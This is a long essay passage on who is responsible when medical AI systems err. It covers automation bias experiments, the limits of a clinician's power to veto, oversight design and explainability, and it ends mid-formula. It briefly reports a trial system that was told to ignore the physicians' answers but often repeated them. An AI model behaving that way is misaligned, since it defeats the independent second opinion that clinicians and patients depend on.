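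A company that runs a medical AI system on its own servers can replace the model overnight, whereas a drug such as lithium carbonate stays the same compound from year to year. Doctors who have learned where the old version tends to fail may not know that their experience is out of date. This bears on their responsibility because it changes what they could have known. But the company can avoid the problem by keeping a version fixed, announcing each change and testing the new version before release. Instruments also get new software. The difference lies mostly in how updates are handled, and it puts a duty on whoever controls them.

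A company may claim trade secrecy and refuse to say what data it trained a system on or how it tested the result. Manufacturers of pulse oximeters don't generally publish their calibration curves either, so secrecy doesn't separate AI from instruments. Still, it matters who caused the user's ignorance. Doctors who prescribe lithium don't know exactly how it works, but nobody is hiding that from them. If a hospital could not learn that a system's data included few patients like its own because the vendor withheld this, the vendor has a weak case for saying that the hospital should have known.

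Sparrow and Hatherley point to a further difference, scale. They expect one system to dominate many tasks, partly because hospitals will feel obliged to buy the best one and partly because the system with the most users collects the most data. They write that an incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, while such a system's mistakes may affect hundreds of thousands. Drugs reach that many people too, so scale mainly distinguishes AI from a human colleague. Scale also affects who can find a mistake, because each doctor sees only a handful of bad outcomes, which look like bad luck. Only someone who collects results from many hospitals is likely to see what they have in common.

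### The colleague who cannot answer

The more of the doctor's reasoning a system does, the more it resembles a colleague, like the senior one on the telephone in Holm and colleagues' comparison. Doctors rely on colleagues without redoing their work, and people don't generally consider this careless in itself.

Verdicchio and Perin try to extend this practice to AI with what they call the principle of confidence. Each member of a surgical team may assume that the others are doing their jobs, without constantly checking on them. This assumption ends when there is clear evidence that someone is failing, and a member who notices must act. Similarly, a doctor could normally rely on a diagnostic system, but she would have to contradict it if she had concrete and serious doubts. Since fair reliance would be the rule, she would not have to prove her innocence every time the system made a mistake.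 She could not claim this protection if she used the system outside its certified purpose.

They see several problems with their own proposal. It assumes that the systems are normally reliable, which may be premature in some cases. A doctor also has to examine an output to some extent to notice that it is suspicious, although the principle was meant to save her from constant checking. Finally, the principle normally applies among people who each have their own duties, and a diagnostic system that fails has not neglected any duty. A surgeon, by contrast, may rely on the anaesthetist partly because the anaesthetist will have to answer for the anaesthetic.

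A doctor can also question a colleague, as Smith and colleagues pointed out. The junior doctor could have asked a cardiologist by phone what made him think of A, whether he had considered E, and what would happen if the patient turned out to have E. She can ask a chatbot the same questions, and the reply may remind her of something useful, even if it doesn't reflect how the chatbot produced its first answer. The chest-pain system gave her only percentages and a recommendation.

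Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel's proposal in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* avoids part of this problem by treating a diagnostic AI system as a source of second opinions. The physician in charge forms her own diagnosis and goes ahead if the system's diagnosis matches it. If the two differ, another physician gives an opinion to resolve the disagreement. Neither physician has to question the system, because a differing diagnosis is only a reason to consult a person whom the first physician can question.

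How well this would work depends on the second physician. In the earlier hypothetical example, the first physician and the system disagree about 26 of 100 patients and are both wrong about 2. If the second physician has the same 20% error rate as the first, and her errors are also independent, she will get about 5 of the 26 wrong. Adding the 2 shared errors gives a total of about 7, compared with 10 if the first physician always deferred to the system.

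But the disputed cases are probably harder than average, and two doctors with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. If the second physician gets more than 8 of the 26 wrong, always following the system would be better for patients. The rule also requires a second opinion for about a quarter of patients in this example. That might be manageable in a radiology department during the day but impossible in an emergency department at night. And the rule does nothing for the 2 patients whom the clinician and the system both get wrong.

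As a proposal about responsibility, it has some appeal, because a human opinion lies behind every diagnosis and two people who can both give reasons discuss any disagreement. But this depends on the physician forming her own opinion first. The junior doctor was following a guideline that required her to enter her findings into the system, and nothing suggests that she had settled on a diagnosis by then, so the system's output was in effect the first and only opinion.

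Hatherley argues that an AI system cannot fill a colleague's place because people can rely on it but cannot trust it. To show the difference, he describes a thief, Stan, who has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday and plans to burgle it next week. Stan relies on Jane to leave, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, does trust the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. On several accounts of trust, this means he believes that his doctor has goodwill towards him or takes his interests as a reason to act. On others, it means he thinks that she ought to help him and would deserve blame if she didn't try. Hatherley argues that AI systems meet neither condition, since they have no motives and are not fit objects of blame.

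One might answer that we often use "trust" more loosely, as when we trust a bridge. Hatherley could accept that and insist that the looser sense leaves out what matters between doctors and patients. But a patient who relies on the system might also be trusting the people who built and tested it, as someone who crosses a bridge perhaps trusts its engineers. This somewhat weakens his conclusion about patients, but it doesn't affect his point about blame. He writes that if a system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, we would look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.

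The most important difference between the system and a colleague seems to be that a colleague shares responsibility for the advice. A cardiologist who gives careless advice over the telephone is partly responsible for what happens, even if the junior doctor made the final decision, but a machine that gives the same advice is not. If the junior doctor's share is the same in both cases, the share the cardiologist would have borne either falls to someone else or disappears. When people use the tool model to hold the junior doctor solely responsible, they give her that share as well, although she did no more than she would have done on the telephone.

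### Does "not a mere tool" mean "agent"?

An AI system can influence people's decisions without being an agent, just as a hospital form can. Sparrow and Hatherley do not treat AI systems as agents or as mere tools. They compare an AI system to a cancer drug when they discuss responsibility, but they also hold that tools are "never just tools", since tools make some things easier to do than others and so affect what people try to do. They worry that AI will lead hospitals to see restoring health as a problem of information and to pay more attention to data than to patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) makes the same point that artefacts affect what decisions people make and how they make them.

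Some philosophers extend moral agency to machines in a restricted sense. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend a "mind-less morality", which does not require moral agents to have free will, mental states or responsibility. They count a system as an agent if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer considers. On their account, an agent is morally good if all its actions stay within some threshold set on those features, and morally evil if any action violates it.

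A frozen image classifier would probably not qualify as an agent. It responds to scans, but it does nothing until it gets one and never changes its own rules. The case is less clear if the company retrains the model every month. To someone on the ward who can't see the engineers, the system appears to change its own rules, while someone who can see them sees people changing it. So the same software could count as an agent on one description and not on the other. This may be harmless in a theory of how to describe systems, but it would be absurd as a way to assign blame, because the engineers' responsibility can't depend on whether someone on the ward can see them. The chapter *Levels of abstraction and morality* also criticises the three criteria and the use of thresholds to classify a system as a moral agent.

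Floridi and Sanders can avoid the absurd result because they separate moral agency from responsibility. On their view, a dosing program could do evil by recommending an overdose and still not be responsible for it. A developer or hospital therefore can't use their theory to shift blame to the software.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz denies that algorithms are moral agents. Verdicchio and Perin quote her claim that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel. She argues, roughly, that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it, and that something that feels nothing cannot value anything or act for moral reasons. One might object that some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we still hold them responsible if they hurt others. Véliz could reply that such people know fear, grief and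 other kinds of suffering, and that this is enough. Her argument then depends on whether moral understanding requires any feeling at all, and it assumes that current systems have none.

Verdicchio and Perin agree with Véliz and add an argument from the purpose of blame. They think we hold people responsible mainly to influence conduct, and that sanctions can do this only if both the offender and society see the act as the offender's own. An AI system cannot see an act as its own, and nobody would feel that punishing the software after a harmful misdiagnosis had achieved justice. This argument depends less on a theory of consciousness than Véliz's does. A system could perhaps change its behaviour in response to penalties, as reinforcement learning systems do, but it would be odd to call that accepting blame.

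Verdicchio and Perin deny that machines are moral agents, but say we should treat them as both "useful instruments" and "dangerous agents lacking morality". The second label is consistent with their denial because "agent" here means something that causes harm. They draw on a nineteenth-century tradition in criminal law for dealing with dangerous people who were not responsible for their acts, for instance because of severe mental illness. Its aim was to prevent further harm, not to punish. Under the same approach, people may suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous software system, while the duties stay with those who make and use it.

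Withdrawing a dangerous medical AI system from use is sensible, but regulators can justify it without calling the system an agent, as they already do with dangerous drugs. Calling it an agent may even cause harm if it leads a hospital or a court to think that the machine bears some of the responsibility.

The recent popularity of the term "agentic" for medical AI makes this confusion more likely. Companies generally use the word for systems that pursue a goal through several steps with little human help, a meaning unrelated to moral agency. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025, and found that they disagreed about what the word meant. Some meant a system that plans subtasks and uses other software to carry them out. Others meant a workflow with fixed steps, or several algorithms that work together.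 A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword", and a fellow in AI ethics and policy said of most current systems, "I would not even call them agentic", because they are good at only one task.

Nearly all the participants said that the clinical systems they knew needed human oversight. One described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes. It cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings. That conclusion is too broad to rest on interviews with twenty people in one country, some recruited through other participants, and the tuberculosis software that Brown and Yamoah describe in Tanzania seems to be a counterexample. But the interviews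 do show that systems can be marketed as much more autonomous than hospitals allow them to be.

The word someone chooses for a medical AI system can serve their own interests. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that developers call their systems mere tools, that the organisations deploying them point to vendors' promises of autonomy, and that clinicians remain liable either way. A company could therefore sell a system as something like a colleague and, after an accident, defend it as an instrument like a thermometer.

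### Which differences bear on responsibility

Suppose the junior doctor had treated her patient for A because of a misleading blood test. The laboratory and the test's maker would be accountable for its accuracy, and she would be accountable for how she interpreted the result, because interpreting it was her job. If she had instead followed a cardiologist's advice, he would have done much of the interpretation for her and would be accountable for how he did it.

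The chest-pain system does the cardiologist's part of the work but, like a blood test, cannot answer for it. The clinician using it could not follow its internal process, but it is no more opaque than lithium or, perhaps, the cardiologist's brain. Her position is different because the system took over the interpretation, she had little evidence about when it fails, and she had nobody to question. The people who sold the system and told her to have confidence in it could have shown her which patients it gets wrong, warned her about the treatment's danger for people with E, or arranged for her to call a cardiologist when she was unsure.

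The comparison with instruments and drugs shows that a clinician isn't excused merely because she couldn't control how the system reached its output, but it doesn't support holding her solely responsible. What she could have done depends partly on the time after the recommendation appeared, when she could still reject it.

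## Is the power to reject a recommendation enough control?

Defenders of the tool model can accept that a clinician cannot follow or steer the system's calculation and still argue that she controls what happens to her patient. An advisory system does not treat patients itself, so its mistakes reach the patient only if she acts on its recommendations, which she is free to reject.

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, contains a careful version of this defence. It argues that general rules cannot cover every patient's circumstances and wishes, so a physician needs some freedom to depart from them, and likewise from an AI system's recommendations. She has no right to ignore a system that demonstrably helps her patients, but she may reject its advice when she has reasons to think it wrong for a particular patient. To use this freedom,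 she needs enough information about the system, the skill to use its output in making her own decision, and a setting that allows her to disagree.

The essay also holds that a physician's freedom to decide matters only to the extent that patients do better with it than without it. If that is right, pointing out that clinicians have a veto is not enough to defend it.

Suppose a guard can turn back any of a hundred sealed parcels, one of which contains a bomb. Unless he turns them all back, he can only guess which one to refuse. If he can weigh the parcels, and bombs are usually heavy, he has more control, although he still can't look inside. Similarly, how much control a clinician gets from being able to reject a recommendation depends on the information she has when deciding whether to reject it.

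### When a veto helps

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the clinician alone diagnoses 80 correctly and the system 90. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 26 patients. The clinician is right in 8 of these cases and the system in 18, or 69 per cent. If she always chose the correct diagnosis when they disagreed, 98 patients would be diagnosed correctly.

No real clinician sorts disagreements perfectly, so it is worth asking how good she has to be. Let *h* be the share of the 8 disagreements she should win in which she overrules the system, and let *f* be the share of the 18 she should lose in which she overrules it anyway. The number of correct diagnoses is then

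90 + 8*h* − 18*f*

and her veto helps only if *h* is more than 2.25 times *f*. Take a clinician who overrules the system in half of the 8 cases and a quarter of the 18. She seems fairly discerning, since she is twice as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. But she gains 4 correct diagnoses and loses 4.5, which leaves her slightly worse off than if she had never overruled it. If she tosses a coin at every disagreement, she ends up with 85.

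This calculation counts all errors as equally bad, and in medicine they rarely are. If missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy, a clinician can reasonably insist on the biopsy even when she thinks the system is probably right that there is no cancer.

The assumption that the errors are independent is also doubtful. A blurred scan can mislead both the clinician and the system, and a system that learned from doctors' labels may have learned some of their mistakes. The table shows how the results for the 100 patients change when this assumption or one of the others changes. The ratio in the fourth column is how many times more likely the clinician must be to overrule the system when only she is right than when only the system is right.

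| Situation | Only she is right | Only the system is right | Ratio she must beat | Correct with perfect sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, as above | 8 | 18 | 2.25 | 98 |
| They share 6 errors | 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 94 |
| She shares all 10 of the system's errors | 0 | 10 | No ratio is enough | 90 |
| Her accuracy falls to 75%, independent errors | 7.5 | 22.5 | 3 | 97.5 |
| The system's accuracy rises to 99%, independent errors | 0.8 | 19.8 | About 25 | 99.8 |

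Shared errors reduce what a veto can achieve, and in the third row every override is a mistake. They also make agreement less reassuring. With independent errors, the two agree on 74 diagnoses, of which 72 (97 per cent) are right. With 6 shared errors, they agree on 82, of which 76 (93 per cent) are right.

The last row is perhaps the biggest problem for the defence, because a veto becomes harder to use well as systems improve. A clinician who overrules a system that is right 99 times in 100 will usually be wrong, and she will get little practice at recognising its failures. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns of a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians who work with a system that seldom errs may stop watching for its errors.

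### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Only experiments can show how well clinicians tell good advice from bad. Two from 2023 used technology that is now outdated, but later researchers have largely followed their method of planting errors in the advice and checking which clinicians catch them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for breast images that helps decide what happens to the patient next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

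Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones, though the last group had only five members.

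These gaps compare accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions, with no unaided baseline, so some of the difference may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. The figures still allow a rough check on whether the power to reject suggestions improved accuracy. If these rates hold for the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced group got about 62% of them right and the very experienced group about 71%. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have got 70%. So even with a system that was wrong 30% of the time, far more often than any hospital would tolerate, most of these radiologists would have done better never to overrule it. Besides following incorrect suggestions, they rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

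The second experiment looked at systems with a consistent bias. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to Physician's Weekly, they had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Each clinician judged two written cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also saw explanations of the predictions.

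The standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' own baseline, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Unlike the mammogram study, this experiment had a baseline without AI, so it supports the stronger conclusion that clinicians who were free to reject the biased advice did worse with it than they had alone.

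Newer experiments with language models have mostly had similar results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the advice for one group on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and that those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower.

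This trial, too, compared flawed advice with sound advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It does show that these physicians remained vulnerable to flawed advice after taking the course, even though they were free not to use the system.

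Doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases also had trouble overcoming bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, which used real admission records, physicians could revise their answers after seeing a model's response. When the response was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse. The physicians tended to rate such responses neutrally or negatively, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong but been unable to correct it. The estimated effect is extremely imprecise (an odds ratio of about 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to nearly 5,900), so only its direction deserves much weight.

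Experience sometimes protects people from following AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans showed harmless variations that the system had marked as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI but only 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Experts did better here than in the mammogram study, although each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition.

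Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in either case. Automation bias might then be one case of a general tendency to rely on advice when unsure, which somewhat weakens the claim that AI is a special threat to clinical judgement.

### Errors that leave nothing to reject

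A clinician can reject a recommendation only if there is one. When a system misses a cancer, it displays nothing there, so the clinician has to find the cancer without any sign that she and the system disagree.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* summarises a test of how AI errors affect people reading mammograms, published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The system had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On these 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. When using AI, the readers also fixed their eyes on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

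The readers did better with false alarms. In another 14 cases, the system had marked something suspicious in a woman without cancer. The readers correctly cleared only 21% of these cases when working alone and 39% when they could see the system's marks. Perhaps the scores beside the marks reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the system gave its marks scores of 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two.

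The 21% is also a sign of shared errors. Before seeing the system's output, the readers had already misjudged most of the images it got wrong. The researchers had filled the test with difficult cases and system errors, so these percentages don't apply to routine screening. But the contrast between missed cancers and false alarms is consistent with marks prompting readers to look and unmarked areas encouraging them to move on.

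Whole hospitals can overlook errors of this kind. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses could dismiss any alert, and presumably dismissed many because so many were false, but this did not help the patients with sepsis for whom no alert had appeared.

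### Gains, and good advice refused

The experiments above mostly concern planted errors, and real systems are right much more often. The evidence that clinicians benefit from assistance is stronger than the evidence that it harms them, because the evidence of benefit includes large trials with real patients.

MASAI, the largest trial that Sánchez discusses, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two readers. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and the screen-reading workload fell by 44%. There was no sign that AI support had led readers to overlook other cancers. If it had, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds in the AI group, but the researchers counted 1.55 per 1,000 women in that group and 1.76 in the other. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or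 how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

In a trial of 685 patients, doctors using a system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without the system.

These trials are good evidence for using the systems but weaker evidence for the veto, because neither had a group in which the system decided alone. The Swedish readers might have improved on the system's judgement or done equally well by following it. The trials do make it hard to argue that clinicians who use AI generally become careless enough to cancel out its benefit.

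Results are less impressive when the task is to reach a diagnosis from a whole case history. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and that doctors may also have asked the wrong questions and so never received good advice. They did not test either explanation.

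*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, calls the refusal of good advice "algorithmic aversion" and treats it as the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment who rejected a fifth of the correct suggestions show that one group can have both problems. If clinicians become more sceptical in general to counter automation bias, both *h* and *f* rise, and the patient gains only if *h* rises sufficiently more than *f*.

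A later trial using the same cases had a better result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compares its analysis with the clinician's, lists where they agree and differ, and criticises both. Of 70 US physicians, some saw the system's analysis before giving their own, and the others answered first. Average scores were 85% for those who saw the AI first and 82% for those who saw it second, compared with 75% for physicians with only conventional resources. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the system and fell in 12.

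Most of the changes were for the better, though about one case in twelve got worse. The physicians were volunteers, nearly all in internal medicine, and they worked with six written cases instead of patients. They did no better than the system alone, which averaged 87%. Using the system improved their answers a good deal, but the trial gives no reason to think that their power to overrule it improved on the system's own answers.

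Sánchez suggests that results are good in screening but mixed in diagnosis because screening outputs are easier to check. When software outlines a possible growth in the bowel, the doctor can look and decide in seconds whether anything is there, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient may take nearly as much reasoning as starting afresh. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits most of the results so far, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

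If this is right, critics of the tool model have put slightly too much weight on how the AI reaches its outputs. An endoscopist can judge what is inside a box the software draws without knowing why the software drew it. She lacks local control, but her veto is worth something because she can check the result quickly and independently. A physician who receives a plausible diagnosis from an AI and has no quick way to check it has the same legal power to refuse, but much less control over whether her patient gets the right treatment.

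### Loss of skill

The worked example treats the clinician's 80% as fixed. If using the system makes her worse at doing the task unaided, her veto loses value over time, as in the fourth row of the table.

The only direct evidence that Sánchez found comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish endoscopy centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres began using it for some procedures. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

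A fall of 6 percentage points is large for doctors with that much experience, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But the study was not randomised. Patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, the season had changed, and other conditions at the centres may have changed too. The study also does not show whether the doctors had lost an ability or were just less attentive on days without the system, or whether the effect would last. The result is a good reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that AI destroys clinical skill.

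Even a real loss of this kind need not harm patients if the system is always available and works well. But the loss would weaken the claim that clinicians are the safeguard when the system fails, since that is when they need the skill they have stopped practising. It would also make blame harder to assign, because a doctor who misses something during a failure after her hospital required her to use AI for years did not choose to become less able to catch it.

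### The clinician in the loop

In writing about regulation, "clinician in the loop" or "human in the loop" means that a clinician reviews each output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in *The BMJ* in May 2026 that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot be relied on to protect patients. They call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems.

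They imagine an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as very likely cancer. If she gives in, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrules the tool, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and if the tool is right, she is liable for the delay.

This resembles Smith and colleagues' no-win dilemma, but effort also matters here. Disagreeing takes more time than clicking to agree, and it exposes the doctor to blame that agreeing would not. Doctors who respond sensibly to these incentives will overrule the system less often than they think they should. The essay on physicians' autonomy made freedom to disagree one of its conditions, and a hospital can fail to meet that condition even if it never forbids disagreement.

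In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that under time pressure, review often shrinks to a cursory approval and oversight becomes symbolic. The experiments cannot confirm this, because their participants had volunteered, knew they were being studied and often had several minutes for each case. But the experiments are also poor evidence against it, because if clinicians miss planted errors under those conditions, they seem unlikely to catch more at the end of a night shift.

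*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reports that on some complex reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone have beaten humans who had access to the same systems. The article adds that such tasks don't capture the breadth of clinical practice, and this is a serious limitation. In a written case, someone has already chosen which facts to record. A doctor at the bedside may see that the patient is swollen with fluid, or learn that he stopped taking his tablets a week ago, and scores on written cases don't measure that advantage.

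### Can better design rescue the veto?

One can accept much of this criticism and conclude that hospitals have set up oversight badly but that it could still work. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that a clinician needs four things: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. The junior doctor was probably able to intervene and perhaps had the authority, on paper, to challenge the output, but she had little knowledge of the system and little time to assess what it produced.

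The list is sensible, but authority and the ability to intervene only let a clinician act on doubts she already has. Knowledge and time can help her decide which recommendations to doubt, but even with both, she may miss an error if the available facts fit the system's wrong answer as well as the right one.

Training is the obvious way to supply knowledge, but the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that a general course leaves much of the problem unsolved. More specific training might do better. If a radiologist knows that a particular system tends to mistake a certain harmless branching of an artery for an aneurysm, she has something definite to check, which a lecture on automation bias doesn't give her.

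Dratsch suggests in the RSNA press release that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can also help. This gives the tool model a forward-looking argument, that clinicians will check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. The argument probably has some merit where checking is possible. Where it isn't, added accountability gives a clinician a reason to protect herself, perhaps by ordering more tests or by following whichever course would be easier to defend afterwards. Neither makes her better at recognising the system's errors.

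Many people recommend that clinicians form their own judgement before they see the output. This is sensible because a clinician who sees the system's answer first may anchor on it, so that the two opinions are no longer independent. Sánchez also recommends this but notes that its effect on diagnosis is unproven. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI first, and they scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps.

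Part of the reason is probably that the physicians' answers anchored the system, rather than the reverse. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to ignore them but often did not. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the system's supposedly independent list in 48% of the cases where the physician had gone first, but in only 3% of those where the AI had. Some overlap is natural when both are right, but a gap that large suggests that the system was partly repeating the physicians' answers. Hospitals could prevent this by having the system finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer. Whether physicians who answer first would then do better remains to be tested.

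A more promising result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial released as a preprint in 2026. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberately planted serious errors in three of the cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. The rating was the average of the scores three other language models gave the advice. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

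The arithmetic shows why this kind of help is needed, since the signal identified particular cases to check instead of serving as a general warning about all of them. But the planted errors may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Researchers had inserted them by hand, so three other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When a real system gets something wrong because the case is misleading, other models may well make the same error and fail to flag it. The physician also now relies on four opaque systems instead of one.

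A hospital can measure whether oversight works under any design it chooses. Sánchez proposes two measures: how often clinicians overrule the system, and how well they perform when they periodically work without it. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because a rate close to zero could mean that nobody is checking, or that the system is excellent and the cases are simple. A hospital would learn more by following up the disagreements to see who was right, which would give it estimates of *h* and *f* for its own staff. It could also plant a few known errors in a simulation and count those that clinicians fail to catch.

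According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the same doubts lead the legal scholar Nicholson Price to argue that hospitals and regulators should give clinicians limited, clearly defined oversight roles for now, with training and monitoring to support them. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate systems for use without constant supervision, partly because the places with the fewest specialists have the least time to supervise. Sánchez cites a partial precedent, a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system for detecting eye disease reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity with no specialist reviewing its results at the time.

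Price's approach would at least make developers and regulators show how safe a system is before they rely on anyone to correct it. At present a company can respond to questions about its system's errors by saying that a clinician will review the output. That is a claim about how clinicians perform, and the company should have to support it with evidence from clinicians who had the same information, and as little time, as the system's users will have. If the evidence shows that clinicians cannot catch a certain kind of error, then a clinician's later failure to catch one is to be expected, and her power to reject the recommendation is a poor reason to blame her.

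## Would an explanation of the output give clinicians the missing control?

An explanation at most lets clinicians inspect the process behind an output, not steer it. A doctor who learns exactly why a system recommended a dose still can't make it give more weight to her patient's weak kidneys. Showing clinicians the process is still an obvious remedy if they can't tell good advice from bad because they can't follow how the system reached it. The explanation may help the doctor use her veto better if it helps her tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

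Whether an explanation gives clinicians control depends partly on the kind of explanation. Some models, such as short decision trees, are readable by design, so anyone who reads one sees the actual route from input to output. For an opaque model, developers can add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, distinguishes global explanations, which describe how the model behaves on average, from local ones, which concern a single output. LIME, a common local method, fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one for similar cases. Mishra calls such explanations the "best guesses" of the simpler model. A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer, either afterwards or beforehand, as a series of steps called a "chain of thought".

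### How a readable model exposed the asthma rule

The pneumonia model that Smith and colleagues mentioned came from a US project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the researchers decided not to try the networks on patients.

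They decided this because of a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a 2017 talk, the project's doctors said the rule was probably a true pattern in the data, because asthmatic patients had been admitted so quickly. The neural networks had presumably learned it too. The researchers could correct how a network handled asthma, but they could not find out what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home.

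Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model from the records of 14,199 patients in that project. It has a separate curve for each of 46 features, such as age or temperature, which converts the patient's value into points. Ten further terms give points for pairs of features, such as age and cancer together. The model adds all the points to a baseline to get a risk score *s*, and the predicted probability of death is

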